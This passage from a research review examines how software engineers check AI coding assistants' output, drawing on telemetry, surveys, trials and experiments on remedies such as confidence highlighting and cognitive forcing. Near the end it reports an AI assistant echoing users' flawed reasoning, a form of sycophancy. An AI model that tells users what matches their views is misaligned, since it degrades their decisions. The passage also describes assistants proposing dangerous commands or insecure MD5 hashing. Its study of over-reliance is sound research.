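|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

Requiring a tester's approval as well as the automatic check would have stopped only six more commands, raising the share stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%. Testers also refused fewer dangerous commands as they saw more prompts, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

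This is much better evidence of automation bias than the 97%, because the testers had a dangerous command to catch and could refuse it with one click. But they worked in a test environment, not on their own projects, so a mistake would have done them little harm, which means L in the cost model was close to zero. Engineers whose own databases are at risk would probably catch more dangerous commands, though the test can't show how many more.

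Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. Of the sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with automatic screening. This comparison is weaker than the test because people had chosen their own mode, and the safety systems may flag different kinds of sessions in each mode. A model also graded the harm.

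Anthropic has shown that automatic screening is better than a typical person clicking through prompts, but not that it is better than careful review. In *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the company described the switch as "arguably a regression" for people who manually approve every action with care. It still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the result, since its agents are more useful to customers when they can run for hours without stopping.

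According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, interactive sessions in the terminal and the VS Code editor now start with automatic screening by default. Future records of manual approvals will therefore mostly cover people who have turned it off. These people may be more careful than average, which will make approval rates harder to use as evidence.

### Fewer questions about finished work

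Anthropic's *The AI Fluency Index* (2026) studies what people say to an assistant rather than what they let an agent do. It covers 9,830 conversations on Claude.ai during one week of January 2026. Anthropic used Claude to look for 11 user behaviours in each conversation, such as clarifying a goal or checking a fact. About 12% of the conversations produced something for the user to keep, such as code, a document or an interactive tool.

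| Behaviour | Difference when the conversation produced code, a document or a tool (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Clarifying the goal | +14.7 |
| Specifying a format | +14.5 |
| Giving examples | +13.4 |
| Refining the result over several messages | +9.7 |
| Questioning the AI's reasoning | −3.1 |
| Checking facts | −3.7 |
| Pointing out missing context | −5.2 |

In the 1,209 conversations that produced something, people gave more instructions but questioned the answers less. The differences in questioning are small, since a gap of 3.7 points is about 45 conversations. Still, people having less to say can't explain them. In the sample as a whole, people who refined an answer over several messages were 5.6 times as likely to question the reasoning, so conversations with more refinement should contain more questioning.

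Anthropic suggests two possible reasons. People may see less need to check work that looks finished, or the tasks may differ, since someone designing a web page has fewer facts to check than someone asking about history. Anthropic also notes that people may have checked the work outside the conversation, where it couldn't record them doing so.

Engineers can run the code an assistant gives them, so the checks that matter most happen outside the conversation. Asking Claude to explain its reasoning isn't verification. An engineer who tests the code on a machine set to New York time, without ever questioning the assistant, has checked more than one who asks three follow-up questions. The index also covers all kinds of users, not just engineers, and most of engineers' work with agents takes place in other programs.

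### Watching programmers for bias

Watching people work can show researchers more of what telemetry misses. In *Cognitive Biases in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, Zhou, Saghi and colleagues (2026) observed seven students and seven professionals for an hour each. The participants chose their own projects and AI tools, and thought aloud as they worked. The researchers divided the sessions into 2,013 actions, such as editing a line or writing a prompt, and judged whether each showed a cognitive bias.

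They found at least one bias in 48.8% of all actions and in 56.4% of the 808 that involved AI. By their counts, the rate for the remaining actions was 43.7%. (The abstract says that AI interactions account for 56.4% of the biased actions, but the counts in the paper put that share at 46.4%.)

These percentages aren't rates of automation bias. The researchers placed automation bias in a category called "suggester preference", along with related tendencies such as deferring to authority. That category accounted for 102 of the AI-related actions, or 12.6%, and appeared among ten of the 14 participants. "Instant gratification", or choosing a quick result despite later problems, was a larger category, with 156 actions. Some categories have little to do with accepting errors. For example, thanking the assistant could count as treating it like a human.

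It is also doubtful that AI made programmers more biased overall. Using the categories from a 2020 study of programmers working without AI, Zhou and colleagues found bias in 47.1% of actions, compared with 45.7% in the earlier study. Within the new study, AI-related actions were more likely to show bias, but this may be because people turn to AI for the tasks they find hardest. The statistical test also overstates the certainty of this difference because it treats the 2,013 actions as independent, although they came from only 14 people.

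One professional who didn't want to deal with HTML asked ChatGPT to build a dashboard entirely in Python and pasted in the code without reading it. When it failed, he did the same with another assistant until a version ran without errors, about seven minutes later. The researchers counted this as suggester preference. Running the code was still a check, though, and it may have been enough for a simple dashboard, but it wouldn't be for code that decides who can log in.

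Another participant pasted in ChatGPT's code for reading a file and got an error. She blamed the programming environment and kept copying the same code until she realized the file path was wrong. A third had received a bad debugging suggestion and later dismissed the correct answer because he mistook it for the earlier one, a case of under-reliance that approval rates can't show.

Zhou and colleagues also found that people later undid, redid or discarded 29.5% of AI-related actions overall, but only about 22% of those that showed suggester preference. The lower rate doesn't show that accepting suggestions uncritically is safer, because people don't undo mistakes they never notice, and the researchers watched each person for only an hour.

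### What expertise changes

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. People made about 70% of the decisions about what to do and 20% of the decisions about how to do it. Claude rated each user's expertise in the task, not in programming generally. An accountant who knew exactly which rules a script had to enforce could count as an expert without knowing the programming language.

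Experts delegated more to the agent, which took 12 actions after a typical expert prompt and about five after a typical novice prompt. Experts also did better, even when Anthropic compared only sessions with the same kind of work, similar economic value and several other features in common. Novices had a success backed by solid evidence, such as passing tests, in 15% of sessions, compared with 28–33% for people rated intermediate or higher. When a session ran into trouble, 4% of novices and 15% of experts still reached that standard. Novices gave up without producing any code in 19% of troubled sessions, compared with 5–7% for everyone else.

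The people who gave the agent the most work per prompt also got the best results, which is a reason not to treat long stretches without supervision as bias. It also suggests that the user's knowledge still matters when the agent writes the code. Most of the benefit came from being competent rather than expert. A background in programming mattered less. Among sessions that produced code, people in software jobs reached verified success 34% of the time and people in other jobs 29%.

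However, the link between expertise and success is partly a result of how they were measured. Claude's rating of expertise took into account what users asked it to verify and whether they corrected it more than it corrected them. Passing tests counted as evidence of success. If the engineer with the login tokens asks for a test with a recently expired token, she looks more expert, and when the test passes, her session looks more successful. This would happen even if the agent had found the right fix without her. A session could also count as a success because all the tests passed, even though none used an expired token.

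PPC Land's *Experienced Claude users succeed 10% more and the gap is widening* describes a separate Anthropic report on a million conversations. People who had used Claude for at least six months succeeded more often than newer users, even when the analysis controlled for task, model and country. If experience mainly made people complacent, their results should have got worse. But people who kept failing may have stopped using Claude, and the measure of success would miss errors discovered after the conversation.

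The share of coding sessions mainly about fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19% in seven months, which may be a sign that engineers are getting less debugging practice. Better models may have made fewer mistakes, or agents may have fixed more of them during other work. New users may also have brought different tasks, and because use was growing quickly, the total number of debugging sessions may not have fallen. The study rates expertise one session at a time, so it can't show whether anyone's skill declined.

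### Who holds the records

Most of this evidence comes from companies that sell the tools. JetBrains worked with university researchers, but confidentiality agreements prevent them from releasing the raw logs. Anthropic's studies rely heavily on Claude to classify what people did, and for privacy reasons its researchers can't read the underlying conversations to check the labels.

Guo reports in *We still don't know how people are really using AI* that researchers complain AI companies release only the data they want the public to see. Anka Reuel of Stanford says there is "no independent source to corroborate it". Data can be selective without being false. Anthropic's figures on inattentive users, for instance, support a feature it wanted to make the default. But Anthropic has also published less flattering findings, such as that users check facts less when Claude produces polished work.

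Outside researchers have begun to get access to usage data on a small scale. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* describes a pilot in which groups from Stanford, Oxford and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, studied their own questions using the company's data. They had to use Anthropic's own analysis tool.

Even with full access to Anthropic's records, researchers could see that a user approved a change, but not whether the code was later used, thrown away or found to be faulty. That information is in employers' bug reports and code histories. Researchers would have to link these to Anthropic's records to find out whether light supervision lets more errors through.

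## What engineers report about their own checking and searching

Telemetry can show that an engineer approved a change, but not whether she read the documentation, asked a colleague or thought hard about the code. She can describe this in a survey or interview, but she may misremember, and few people like to admit that they skip checks.

### Searching the web and asking AI

Stack Overflow's 2026 annual survey drew about 30,900 responses from 169 countries. In it, 83% of respondents said they search online for answers and 70% said they ask an AI (*The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!*, 2026). People could choose more than one answer, so at least 53% do both (83 + 70 − 100).

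Most of these people use AI but still search the web. Their answers don't show how often they do each, since someone who asks an assistant forty times a day and searches once a week would tick both boxes. "Searching online" may also mean reading the AI summary at the top of Google's results.

Of the people surveyed, 64% said they visited Stack Overflow less for simple questions. The share who said they visited more to check the sources of AI answers was 16%, lower than in 2025.

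About 93% of respondents said it was at least somewhat important for AI answers to cite their sources, and 52% said it was very important. They may not open the citations, though, since people in the browsing studies seldom clicked on sources. An engineer may value a link only as a sign that the answer has a source. Stack Overflow has a commercial stake in this result.

The people who answer Stack Overflow's survey aren't typical of all developers either. Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026) notes that Stack Overflow promotes the survey mainly through its own website, blog and email list. Developers who have stopped visiting the site are less likely to see the survey, so it probably overstates how much developers still search the web.

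### Why trust seemed to triple

More than 87% of respondents had some trust in AI output, compared with 31% in 2025, according to Stack Overflow (2026). The 87% is the total of the first four answers below.

| Answer in 2026 | Share |
|---|---|
| I trust it when I can easily verify the output | 48.0% |
| I trust it for many tasks, but not important work decisions | 16.3% |
| I trust it for low-risk work tasks only | 16.3% |
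| I trust it for many tasks, including important work decisions | 6.6% |
| I do not trust it for most work tasks | 12.3% |
| Not sure, or I do not use AI tools | 0.5% |

This is not good evidence that trust rose, because the question changed. The 2025 survey measured trust in the accuracy of AI output, and more developers distrusted it than trusted it (Vella and Blincoe, 2026, *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering*). The 2026 survey let people say when they trust AI. An engineer who doubts an assistant's accuracy and tests everything it gives her might have reported distrust in 2025. In 2026 she would probably choose the first answer and count towards the 87%, without having changed her mind.

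The result also depends on which answers count as trust. In this survey, 23% said they trusted AI for many tasks, whether or not they also trusted it with important decisions. By that measure, trust is lower than the 31% reported for 2025. We can't tell from the two surveys whether trust rose or fell.

Stack Overflow describes the 48% as people who trust AI only for low-risk, easily verifiable tasks, but the answer they chose included nothing about risk. Their answer fits the cost model, in which people should check more when checking takes little effort, but it doesn't show how often they actually check.

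### How many developers use AI

Adoption figures need the same caution, because Stack Overflow changed its question in 2026. From 2023 to 2025, it asked whether people used AI tools in their "development process". In 2026 it asked about AI tools or agents in their "role at work" and gave respondents a list of tools to tick. Someone who uses a chatbot only for emails could answer no to the old question and yes to the new one. The list may also have reminded people of tools they would otherwise have forgotten.

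Our World in Data also changed its definition of a professional. It used to count people who called themselves developers by profession, but the 2026 survey didn't include that question. Our World in Data now counts people who write code as a primary part of their job.

AI use has still grown. In 2025, 47% of respondents used AI tools every day. Stack Overflow's *Domain expertise still wanted* reports that 58% did in February 2026, based on a smaller survey of almost 900 users that the company designed with OpenAI. The share using AI to learn rose from 37% in 2024 to 44% in 2025 and 64% in February 2026. In the main 2026 survey, about 80% said they used AI for at least an hour a day.

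In Stack Overflow's surveys, the share of respondents who reported using eight or more resources to learn to code fell from about 49% in 2024 to 9% in 2025 and 7% in February 2026. AI is unlikely to explain most of the steep fall between 2024 and 2025, because people who didn't use AI also reported using fewer resources. Some of the fall may come from how Stack Overflow asked the question, since it had to adjust the 2024 answers to match the later ones.

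### Asking AI first

A survey question about what people try first reveals more about how they search than a list of everything they use. In February 2026, 36% of early-career developers and 39% of mid-career developers turned to AI first when learning something. Among experienced developers, 30% turned first to documentation and 29% to AI. Only 1% of respondents used AI alone, while 58% used it with technical documentation.

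Vella and Blincoe surveyed professional engineers who used AI assistants, first in October 2024 and again in April 2025, and 95 people answered both times. Many said they now asked AI before searching the web. In the first survey, one described going to ChatGPT before any search engine, and in the second, another called AI "my first source of information". By the second survey, people tended to describe this as normal rather than new.

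These accounts are convincing partly because participants brought up searching themselves when the researchers asked how AI had changed their work. Because the researchers didn't ask about searching directly, the study doesn't show what share of engineers made the change. Its participants also all used AI, and 41% of those in the first survey lived in New Zealand.

The researchers asked whether people spent more or less time on six tasks when using AI, on a scale where 3 means about the same and lower numbers mean less time. Between the first and second surveys, the average rose from 2.52 to 2.77 for testing and from 2.93 to 3.16 for reviewing code, and fell from 2.10 to 1.92 for writing code. None of these changes was statistically significant on its own, but the overall balance shifted towards reviewing, testing and debugging.

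Engineers felt that AI had reduced the time they spent testing, though by less in the second survey. They may have been testing less, or the AI may have been writing the tests for them. Vella and Blincoe also suggest that engineers who scan a suggestion before accepting it may not count that as testing or review.

Some participants reported checking AI output less over time, and others reported checking it more. One recalled using the tools "a lot more cautiously with a lot more fact checking" six months earlier. Another was spending more time asking whether code was correct, secure and maintainable. A third wouldn't risk their reputation on an AI answer and always looked for confirmation elsewhere.

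*Exploring Dependence, Overreliance, and Addiction Related Behaviors* (De Souza Santos, Santos and colleagues, 2026) found a similar mix of caution and habit among 119 software practitioners. Most said they would not be comfortable putting AI-generated code into production without human review, but about half said they often or very often chose AI over other resources, such as documentation or talking to peers. Senior practitioners did so less often.

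The researchers treat this preference for asking an assistant first as a sign of over-reliance. But an engineer who asks first can still test the answers, so the preference doesn't mean that she accepts wrong ones.

It's also hard to know how seriously to take the tick-box answers. On most of the ten questions about addiction-like behaviour, such as failing to cut down or becoming irritable when the tools were unavailable, more than half of respondents chose "often" or "very often". Yet when people described a day without AI in their own words, 35 of the 119 expected little or no effect. One would "switch to Google and Stack Overflow". All the addiction questions described problems, and some people may have agreed too readily. The researchers recruited most participants through Prolific, a website for paid research, and say their figures aren't estimates of how common these behaviours are.

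### Who says they always check

Survey results seem to differ sharply on how often developers check AI-generated code. For *Technical Debt Risks in AI-Assisted Software Development*, Jahan, Alam and colleagues (2026) surveyed 137 software professionals in Bangladesh in June 2026 and interviewed 20 of them in September. Of those surveyed, 89.8% said they always or often verified AI-generated code before using it. A survey by Sonar, which sells code review tools, found that fewer than half of developers reviewed AI-generated code before committing it (saving it to the project's history). Yet 96% didn't fully trust the code to work correctly, according to ITPro's *So much for ‘trust but verify’*.

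Much of the gap probably comes from the wording. Sonar's figure appears to cover only developers who always check. The comparable figure from Bangladesh is 55.5%, and another 34.3% said they often check. Someone who checks nine changes out of ten would count as a regular checker in the Bangladesh survey but would be left out of Sonar's figure. The Bangladesh survey had only 137 respondents, which gives the 55.5% a margin of error of about eight percentage points, so the two surveys may not disagree.

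The surveys also asked about checking at different stages. A developer might run a snippet before using it, which counts as verification, and then commit the finished file without reviewing it. Neither sample is random, and Jahan and colleagues recruited through social media and professional networks. Sonar also benefits commercially if companies believe their developers don't check enough, which doesn't make its figure wrong but does give it a reason to emphasize "always" over "often".

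In response to a later question in the Bangladesh survey, 14 people (10.2%) said they "rarely validate" AI-generated code before production. The same number had not chosen "always" or "often" earlier. If they were the same people, the two sets of answers are mostly consistent.

Respondents were more critical of other developers' checking than of their own. In the same survey, 63.5% agreed that developers may rely on AI-generated code without proper testing, and 47.4% had seen the quality of code review fall. They could be right about both themselves and others, since a few careless colleagues can cause trouble for a whole team. But they may also judge their own checking by their intentions and other people's by the results.

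Records of public projects give some support to the claim that most people review AI code. In *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) looked at pull requests, which are proposed changes that others can review before they are added to a project. In mid-2025, more than half of the accepted pull requests written by AI agents had received no human review. By early 2026, that share had fallen to around 14%, about the same as for pull requests written by people.

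The reviewer is often the person who told the agent to write the code. Earlier research found that this person was the only reviewer on 40.1% of agents' pull requests, while 21.5% of human pull requests had no independent reviewer. Agarwal and colleagues found that agents' work received more independent review than people's work if this person counted as independent, and less if they didn't. A recorded review also doesn't show how carefully anyone read the code.

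### What people mean by checking

An engineer who says she verified an answer may have run a full set of tests or only glanced at the code. Jahan and colleagues gave people a list of methods and asked which they usually used. O'Brien and colleagues asked researchers who program to describe, in their own words, how they had judged the AI's output on one occasion.

| Method | Chosen from a list by software professionals | Described by researchers who program |
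|---|---|---|
| Reading the code | 78.1% | 19.4% |
| Running automated tests | 46.0% | 2.8% |
| Consulting documentation or another reference | 45.3% | 8.9% |
| Asking another person to review it | 32.8% | 2.0% |

Some of the difference comes from who was surveyed, because researchers test their software less formally than companies do. But 28.7% of these researchers said they regularly used unit tests, which check small parts of a program automatically, and only 2.8% mentioned a test suite for the task they described. People may tick every method they ever use, but when describing a single task, leave out steps they took for granted. The actual rate in everyday work probably lies between the two columns.

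Nine of the 20 people Jahan and colleagues interviewed checked one AI with another, but only two of the 506 researchers' accounts, which date from summer 2025, mention doing so. This can be useful when the models disagree, because the engineer then knows she has something to resolve. Agreement is less informative, since different models can make the same mistake.

A developer who fully intends to check generated code can still have too much of it to review. One interviewee in Bangladesh generated about 65,000 lines of code in five days and, after two weeks of reviewing, still hadn't opened every file. A survey respondent described pushing code without review because of a deadline.

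In Sonar's survey, 61% of developers agreed that AI often produces code that looks correct but isn't reliable, and 38% said reviewing AI code took more effort than reviewing colleagues' code. Polished code lacks the untidiness that can prompt a reviewer to look closer at a colleague's work. One of Vella and Blincoe's participants judged the author instead, and trusted heavy AI users much less to know what their own code did.

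### Using AI only where they can check it

*Verification-Conditioned Use* (Bastos and Ribeiro, 2026) reports on interviews with 13 interns and junior developers in Brazil. They decided whether to use AI mainly by considering whether they could judge the result. One said, "I only use AI for things I already know how to do". Participants tended to give AI routine work, such as page layouts and tests, and to make decisions about architecture and business rules themselves.

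This rule makes sense under the cost model because people who know a subject are more likely to spot an error. One junior developer broke it by letting AI write a business rule for a financial project without understanding it. The client noticed the mistake, and the team had to undo the work.

The juniors' own accounts suggest that they applied the rule loosely. They also gave AI work involving outside libraries that they didn't think were worth studying, and they had begun taking technical questions to AI first. One said, "I practically don't look at documentation anymore". A junior who asks AI about an unfamiliar library and skips its documentation is using AI where errors are hardest to spot.

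Following the rule strictly also has a drawback. Juniors learn to judge code partly by writing it and fixing their mistakes, but those in the study were giving much of that work to AI. Bastos and Ribeiro call this the "formative paradox". Several participants felt they were learning less deeply, but the study didn't test what they could do without help.

Nearly all of the juniors said that AI creates dependence, and nearly all denied being dependent themselves. One said colleagues had become "hostage to a prompt" but described his own use of AI as empowering. Surveys that ask people only whether they depend on AI may therefore underestimate dependence. But people who volunteer to discuss AI may be more careful than their colleagues, and a sample of 13 is too small to show whether that explains the pattern.

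Students in a group setting were more willing to admit not checking. *Surrendering and Reclaiming Judgment* (Cassee, Akirmak and colleagues, 2026) studied 43 software engineering students who used AI throughout a semester-long team project. In one discussion, the moderator asked what they did when they couldn't tell whether AI's information was right. One said they would "try to keep going", another said "Cross your fingers", and four others nodded.

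The students had short deadlines, and many were using unfamiliar technology. Some ended up with code they couldn't understand, which led them to rely on AI even more because asking it for each repair was quicker than learning how the whole program worked. Others already knew enough to judge the AI's work, or learned enough during the project.

The survey's fixed-choice questions didn't detect this loss of judgement, which emerged only when students described their work in their own words. Even then, their general statements could be misleading. Students repeatedly denied letting AI make decisions about architecture, but one described asking it which files the server side of the program needed and what to put in them, a choice that largely determines the architecture.

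The juniors in Brazil may have been more careful than the students because mistakes at work have real consequences. They may also have been more guarded, since they spoke alone to an interviewer and some came from the researcher's personal network. The students could hear classmates admit the same thing.

### When developers felt faster but were slower

In a 2025 trial by METR, 16 experienced open-source developers did 246 real tasks, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. Dubach reports in *93% of developers use AI coding tools. Productivity hasn't moved* that tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a plausible range of 2% to 39%, even though the developers thought AI had made them 20% faster.

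The slowdown is now mainly of historical interest because the tools have improved so much. The engineers' misjudgement of it matters more here. They were experts working on code they knew well, yet on average they thought AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down. Reports that AI saves time are therefore weak evidence that it does. This applies to the 69% of Vella and Blincoe's participants who felt they spent less time overall on the six tasks.

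The trial didn't compare how much developers said they checked with how much they actually checked. People may remember opening the documentation more accurately than they can estimate how long a task would otherwise have taken. But they have more reason to exaggerate their checking, because it sounds responsible.

But in the experiment with six chatbot answers, many people checked more consistently than they said they did. JetBrains found a milder mismatch when it compared editor logs with survey answers. Discounting every claim about checking by the same amount would therefore be wrong.

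METR tried to repeat the trial with newer tools, using 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Returning developers were an estimated 18% faster with AI and new recruits 4% faster, but neither estimate ruled out a slowdown. METR thinks developers probably gain more from AI than they did in early 2025, but calls its data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the increase, as quoted in Birchtree's *An update from the study that said devs were actually slower*.

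The main difficulty METR (2026) reports is that more developers were unwilling to do half their work without AI, even for $50 an hour on tasks they chose themselves. Between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. The study therefore missed the people and tasks likely to benefit most, and probably underestimated the gains. Conffab's *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* quotes two further problems. METR had cut the pay from $150 an hour, and it couldn't reliably measure time when developers ran several agents at once.

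A developer who refuses to work without AI may still be able to. If AI saves several hours on a task, $50 an hour may not make up for the extra time and tedium of working without it. But someone who can no longer do the task alone would also refuse, so a refusal doesn't show whether a developer has lost the ability.

This also makes skill loss harder to study, because researchers have to test engineers without AI. If the engineers who rely on AI most decline to take part, the volunteers will tend to be people who still work comfortably without it, and researchers could find little loss of skill even if many engineers had lost a great deal.

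## Tests of ways to make people check more

Most engineers say they already check AI answers, so telling them to check probably won't change much. Researchers have instead tried changing the situation in which people decide whether to check. The main remedies change different quantities in the cost model.

| Remedy | Effect in the cost model | Example for the engineer with the login tokens |
|---|---|---|
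| Make checking easier | Lowers c | The assistant links to the passage about time zones |
| Mark doubtful answers | Gives a better idea of p for each answer | The editor highlights the line that removes the time zone |
| Make people think first | Makes them pay part of c before they see the answer | She writes down the likely cause before the assistant replies |
| Train people | Raises d and lowers c | She practises finding faults in AI-written fixes |

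A good remedy reduces over-reliance without making people reject correct answers. It also has to keep working once people are used to it, but most experiments last less than an hour.

### Marking doubtful answers

Spatharioti and colleagues followed their car experiment with a second one, in which 120 people used an AI tool running on GPT-3. The model assigns a probability to each piece of text it produces. For some participants, the tool highlighted a measurement in red if its probability was 50% or lower. Others saw these red highlights and green ones on the more probable measurements. A control group saw plain text.

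On the pair of cars where the tool tended to make a mistake, 26% of the control group chose correctly, compared with 53% of those who saw red highlights and 58% who saw both colours. All three groups did about equally well on the two routine pairs, so the highlights don't seem to have made people reject correct answers.

The highlights worked by prompting people to ask again. Among participants who put the whole comparison into their first query, 15 of 31 with highlighting asked a meaningful follow-up question on the difficult pair, compared with 2 of 19 without it.

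However, the experiment was unusually favourable to highlighting, because the researchers gave the model the correct measurements for every query except the first about the difficult pair. The highlights therefore marked real errors, and asking the same tool again usually produced the right figure, although this is normally a poor check.

In code, a model's probabilities are a weaker guide to errors. It may assign a low probability to each of several variable names when any would work, and a high probability to a bad fix that is common on forums. O'Brien and colleagues cite a study in which highlighting code by probability did not change programmers' behaviour. *When Should I Trust This?* cites a more successful approach, highlighting code that programmers were likely to edit. This helped them finish faster, but that doesn't mean they caught more errors.

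*When Should I Trust This?* also reports a much larger experiment on confidence labels and similar indicators. Each of 5,151 US adults saw one screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about a house plant, a physics problem or a drug dose. Some saw a correct answer and others an incorrect one. The answer came either with no indicator or with one of five, such as "high confidence", "30%" or a row of source icons.

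People who saw some sign of confidence rated answers marked high confidence 3.77 out of 5 for accuracy, and answers marked low confidence 3.62. Their ratings of right and wrong answers differed by about the same amount. The researchers assigned the labels regardless of whether the answers were right, so the experiment shows how strongly people respond to a label. Even a perfectly accurate label would probably have shifted their ratings only slightly.

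The indicators stopped affecting trust once people learned whether the answer was right, which isn't surprising, since the indicators then added no information. A more serious limitation is that participants didn't have to use the answer and couldn't check it. The experiment measured opinions, so it can't show whether indicators change over-reliance or under-reliance.

Eight AI users interviewed for the same paper interpreted confidence percentages in different ways. Some took the percentage as the chance that the answer was right, and others as the share of the answer that was accurate or how closely the answer matched its source. One assumed that high confidence meant the AI had already verified the answer. An engineer who reads the percentage that way would check less because of it.

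Explicit warnings don't always work for developers either. In *Exploring the Impact of Intervention Methods on Developers’ Security Behavior*, Naiakshina, Yardim and Serafini (2025) gave 76 freelance developers a password-storage task. Some had an assistant that suggested MD5, an old hashing method that makes stolen passwords easy to crack. Security prompts, warnings and official guidelines made developers more aware of security, but 32% of those warned about insecure suggestions still accepted a weak one. They mistakenly thought it was secure, and many were confident that it was.

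A developer who reads a warning learns that p is high, but not how to recognize a secure solution. The trial also couldn't show whether warnings would make developers reject good advice, because the assistant's suggestion was insecure.

### Explanations and sources

Explanations can make people more likely to accept both right and wrong answers. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, asked 308 people difficult yes-or-no questions, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. A fictional AI answered each question, and half of its answers were wrong. Each answer came with an explanation, links to sources, both or neither.

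| What came with the answer | Over-reliance | Under-reliance |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 78% | 33% |
| Explanation | 83% | 22% |
| Sources | 68% | 27% |
| Explanation and sources | 77% | 20% |

The explanations barely helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. ChatGPT had written explanations for both, and when they came without sources, people rated the AI's justification 5.5 out of 7 whether the answer was right or wrong. In medicine, too, explanations don't consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase clinicians' trust in wrong recommendations, according to the review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*.

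An explanation helps when it makes an error easy to see, as when a highlighted route through a maze runs into a wall. Three of Kim and colleagues' 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One said that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which makes the share about half. People still accepted 70% of the wrong answers with contradictory explanations, compared with 83% of those with consistent ones. The difference may partly come from the questions themselves, because the contradictions arose by chance and affected only three questions.

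A test an engineer can run is more useful to her than a paragraph about why a fix works. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) states that "an explanation without a practical check is context."

Sources alone came closest to a good remedy, because they reduced over-reliance without raising under-reliance. But 189 of the 308 participants never clicked one. When the AI was wrong, people who opened a source answered correctly 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had sources but didn't open them. The sources were real and mostly accurate, so even people who opened them usually kept the wrong answer.

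The best design also depends on how often the AI is right. If people behaved the same way with a more accurate AI, showing explanations with the sources would lead to more correct decisions than showing sources alone once the AI was right more than about 57% of the time. If the AI was right 95% of the time, people would decide correctly 77% of the time with explanations and sources, and 71% with sources alone. Someone who accepted every answer would be right 95% of the time. When people can't answer a question themselves, a remedy that makes them more suspicious can therefore do more harm than good, unless missing an error is far worse than rejecting a right answer.

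### Answering before the AI does

Cognitive forcing makes people think about a problem before they can accept an AI's answer. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested it with 199 people in *To Trust or to Think*. Participants looked at photos of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a replacement for it. A simulated AI identified the ingredient correctly 75% of the time.

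The experiment tested three ways of forcing people to think before accepting the AI's suggestion. People either made their own choice first and could revise it after seeing the suggestion, waited 30 seconds for the suggestion, or had to click a button to see it. A comparison group saw the suggestion and an explanation immediately. The three kinds of forcing worked about equally well.

| Choosing the ingredient | Suggestion shown immediately | Cognitive forcing | No AI |
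|---|---|---|---|
| Over-reliance | 64% | 48% | – |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 8% | 27% | 49% |
| Correct overall | 56% | 57% | 42% |

Forcing cut over-reliance by a quarter but didn't improve overall results, probably because people also rejected more right answers. A rough calculation from the averages suggests that when the AI was right, people chose correctly about 67% of the time with forcing [(0.57 − 0.25 × 0.27) / 0.75] and about 72% without it. The difference may be due to chance. If it is real, forcing would lower overall accuracy with an AI that was right 95% of the time.

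People liked forcing less than having the answer immediately and found it more complex to use. When the AI was wrong, they tended to do best with the designs they liked and trusted least. The benefit was clearest among people who enjoy effortful thinking, whose over-reliance fell from 77% to 57%. Among everyone else, it fell from 50% to 37%, which was not statistically significant.

Engineers may get used to extra steps meant to make them check. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) suggests that even an extra click can slow people down at critical moments. But Claude Code's permission prompts already required a click, and testers still approved 86% of the dangerous commands. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* warns that experienced reviewers may learn to type meaningless text into a box that asks for their reasoning. It adds that if deadlines stay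 impossible, the extra step may leave reviewers less time for the most serious cases.

*Exploring the Design Space of Cognitive Engagement Techniques with AI-Generated Code* (Kazemitabaar, Huang and colleagues, 2024) tested ways to make people think about AI-written code in a study of 82 programming students. Some students got solutions to four problems immediately. Others had to complete a task with the code first, such as predicting the values of its variables or putting its scrambled lines in order. In the most promising version, the AI asked what each step should do before revealing the line of code. When students later solved similar problems without AI, those who had used this version averaged 58 points, compared with 31.5 for those who had received the code immediately.

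The difference was not statistically significant, with only 10 or 11 students in each group. The students who answered questions had also spent about 50% longer on the practice problems. In a second study, with 42 students, the same technique brought students' estimates of their own coding ability closer to their actual performance. This could help with checking, since an engineer who overrates her skill will also overestimate d.

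The research measured learning rather than over-reliance, because the AI's solutions were correct in all but one version. In that version, students had to find bugs the AI had planted, and their average frustration was 73 out of 100, compared with 47 for students who received the code immediately. Some forms of forcing may also replace checks people would have made anyway. Students who received the code immediately ran it 3.9 times on average. Those who had to write it from an outline had already tested their code during the exercise, and they ran the finished version only 0.3 times on average.

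### Training people to check

Practice with planted bugs is feasible on a larger scale. In *When AI Is Wrong on Purpose*, researchers warned 917 students that the AI was likely to make mistakes and told them to read its code carefully. All but 20 solved at least two of the five problems, enough for course credit. Students could manage the exercise, but this doesn't show that it made them better at checking later.

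Training may also make people more suspicious without improving their judgment. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026) describes a short workshop for middle-school students using AI for science problems. Afterwards, they accepted fewer vague prompts and asked more follow-up questions than other students did, but they weren't clearly better at telling vague prompts from adequate ones. An engineer who became more suspicious in this way would accept fewer wrong answers but also reject more right ones.

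*The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy* (2026) tested training in how to write prompts. Sixty people first ranked items for a survival scenario on their own, then made a final ranking with an AI assistant. People whose own ranking was poor also got worse advice from the AI, apparently because it echoed their reasoning. Training reduced this echoing and improved the advice, but some errors still carried over.

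Cognitive forcing requires care because if an engineer works out her own diagnosis first and then includes it in her question, the assistant may just agree with her. She will get a more independent opinion if she keeps her diagnosis to herself until the assistant has replied.

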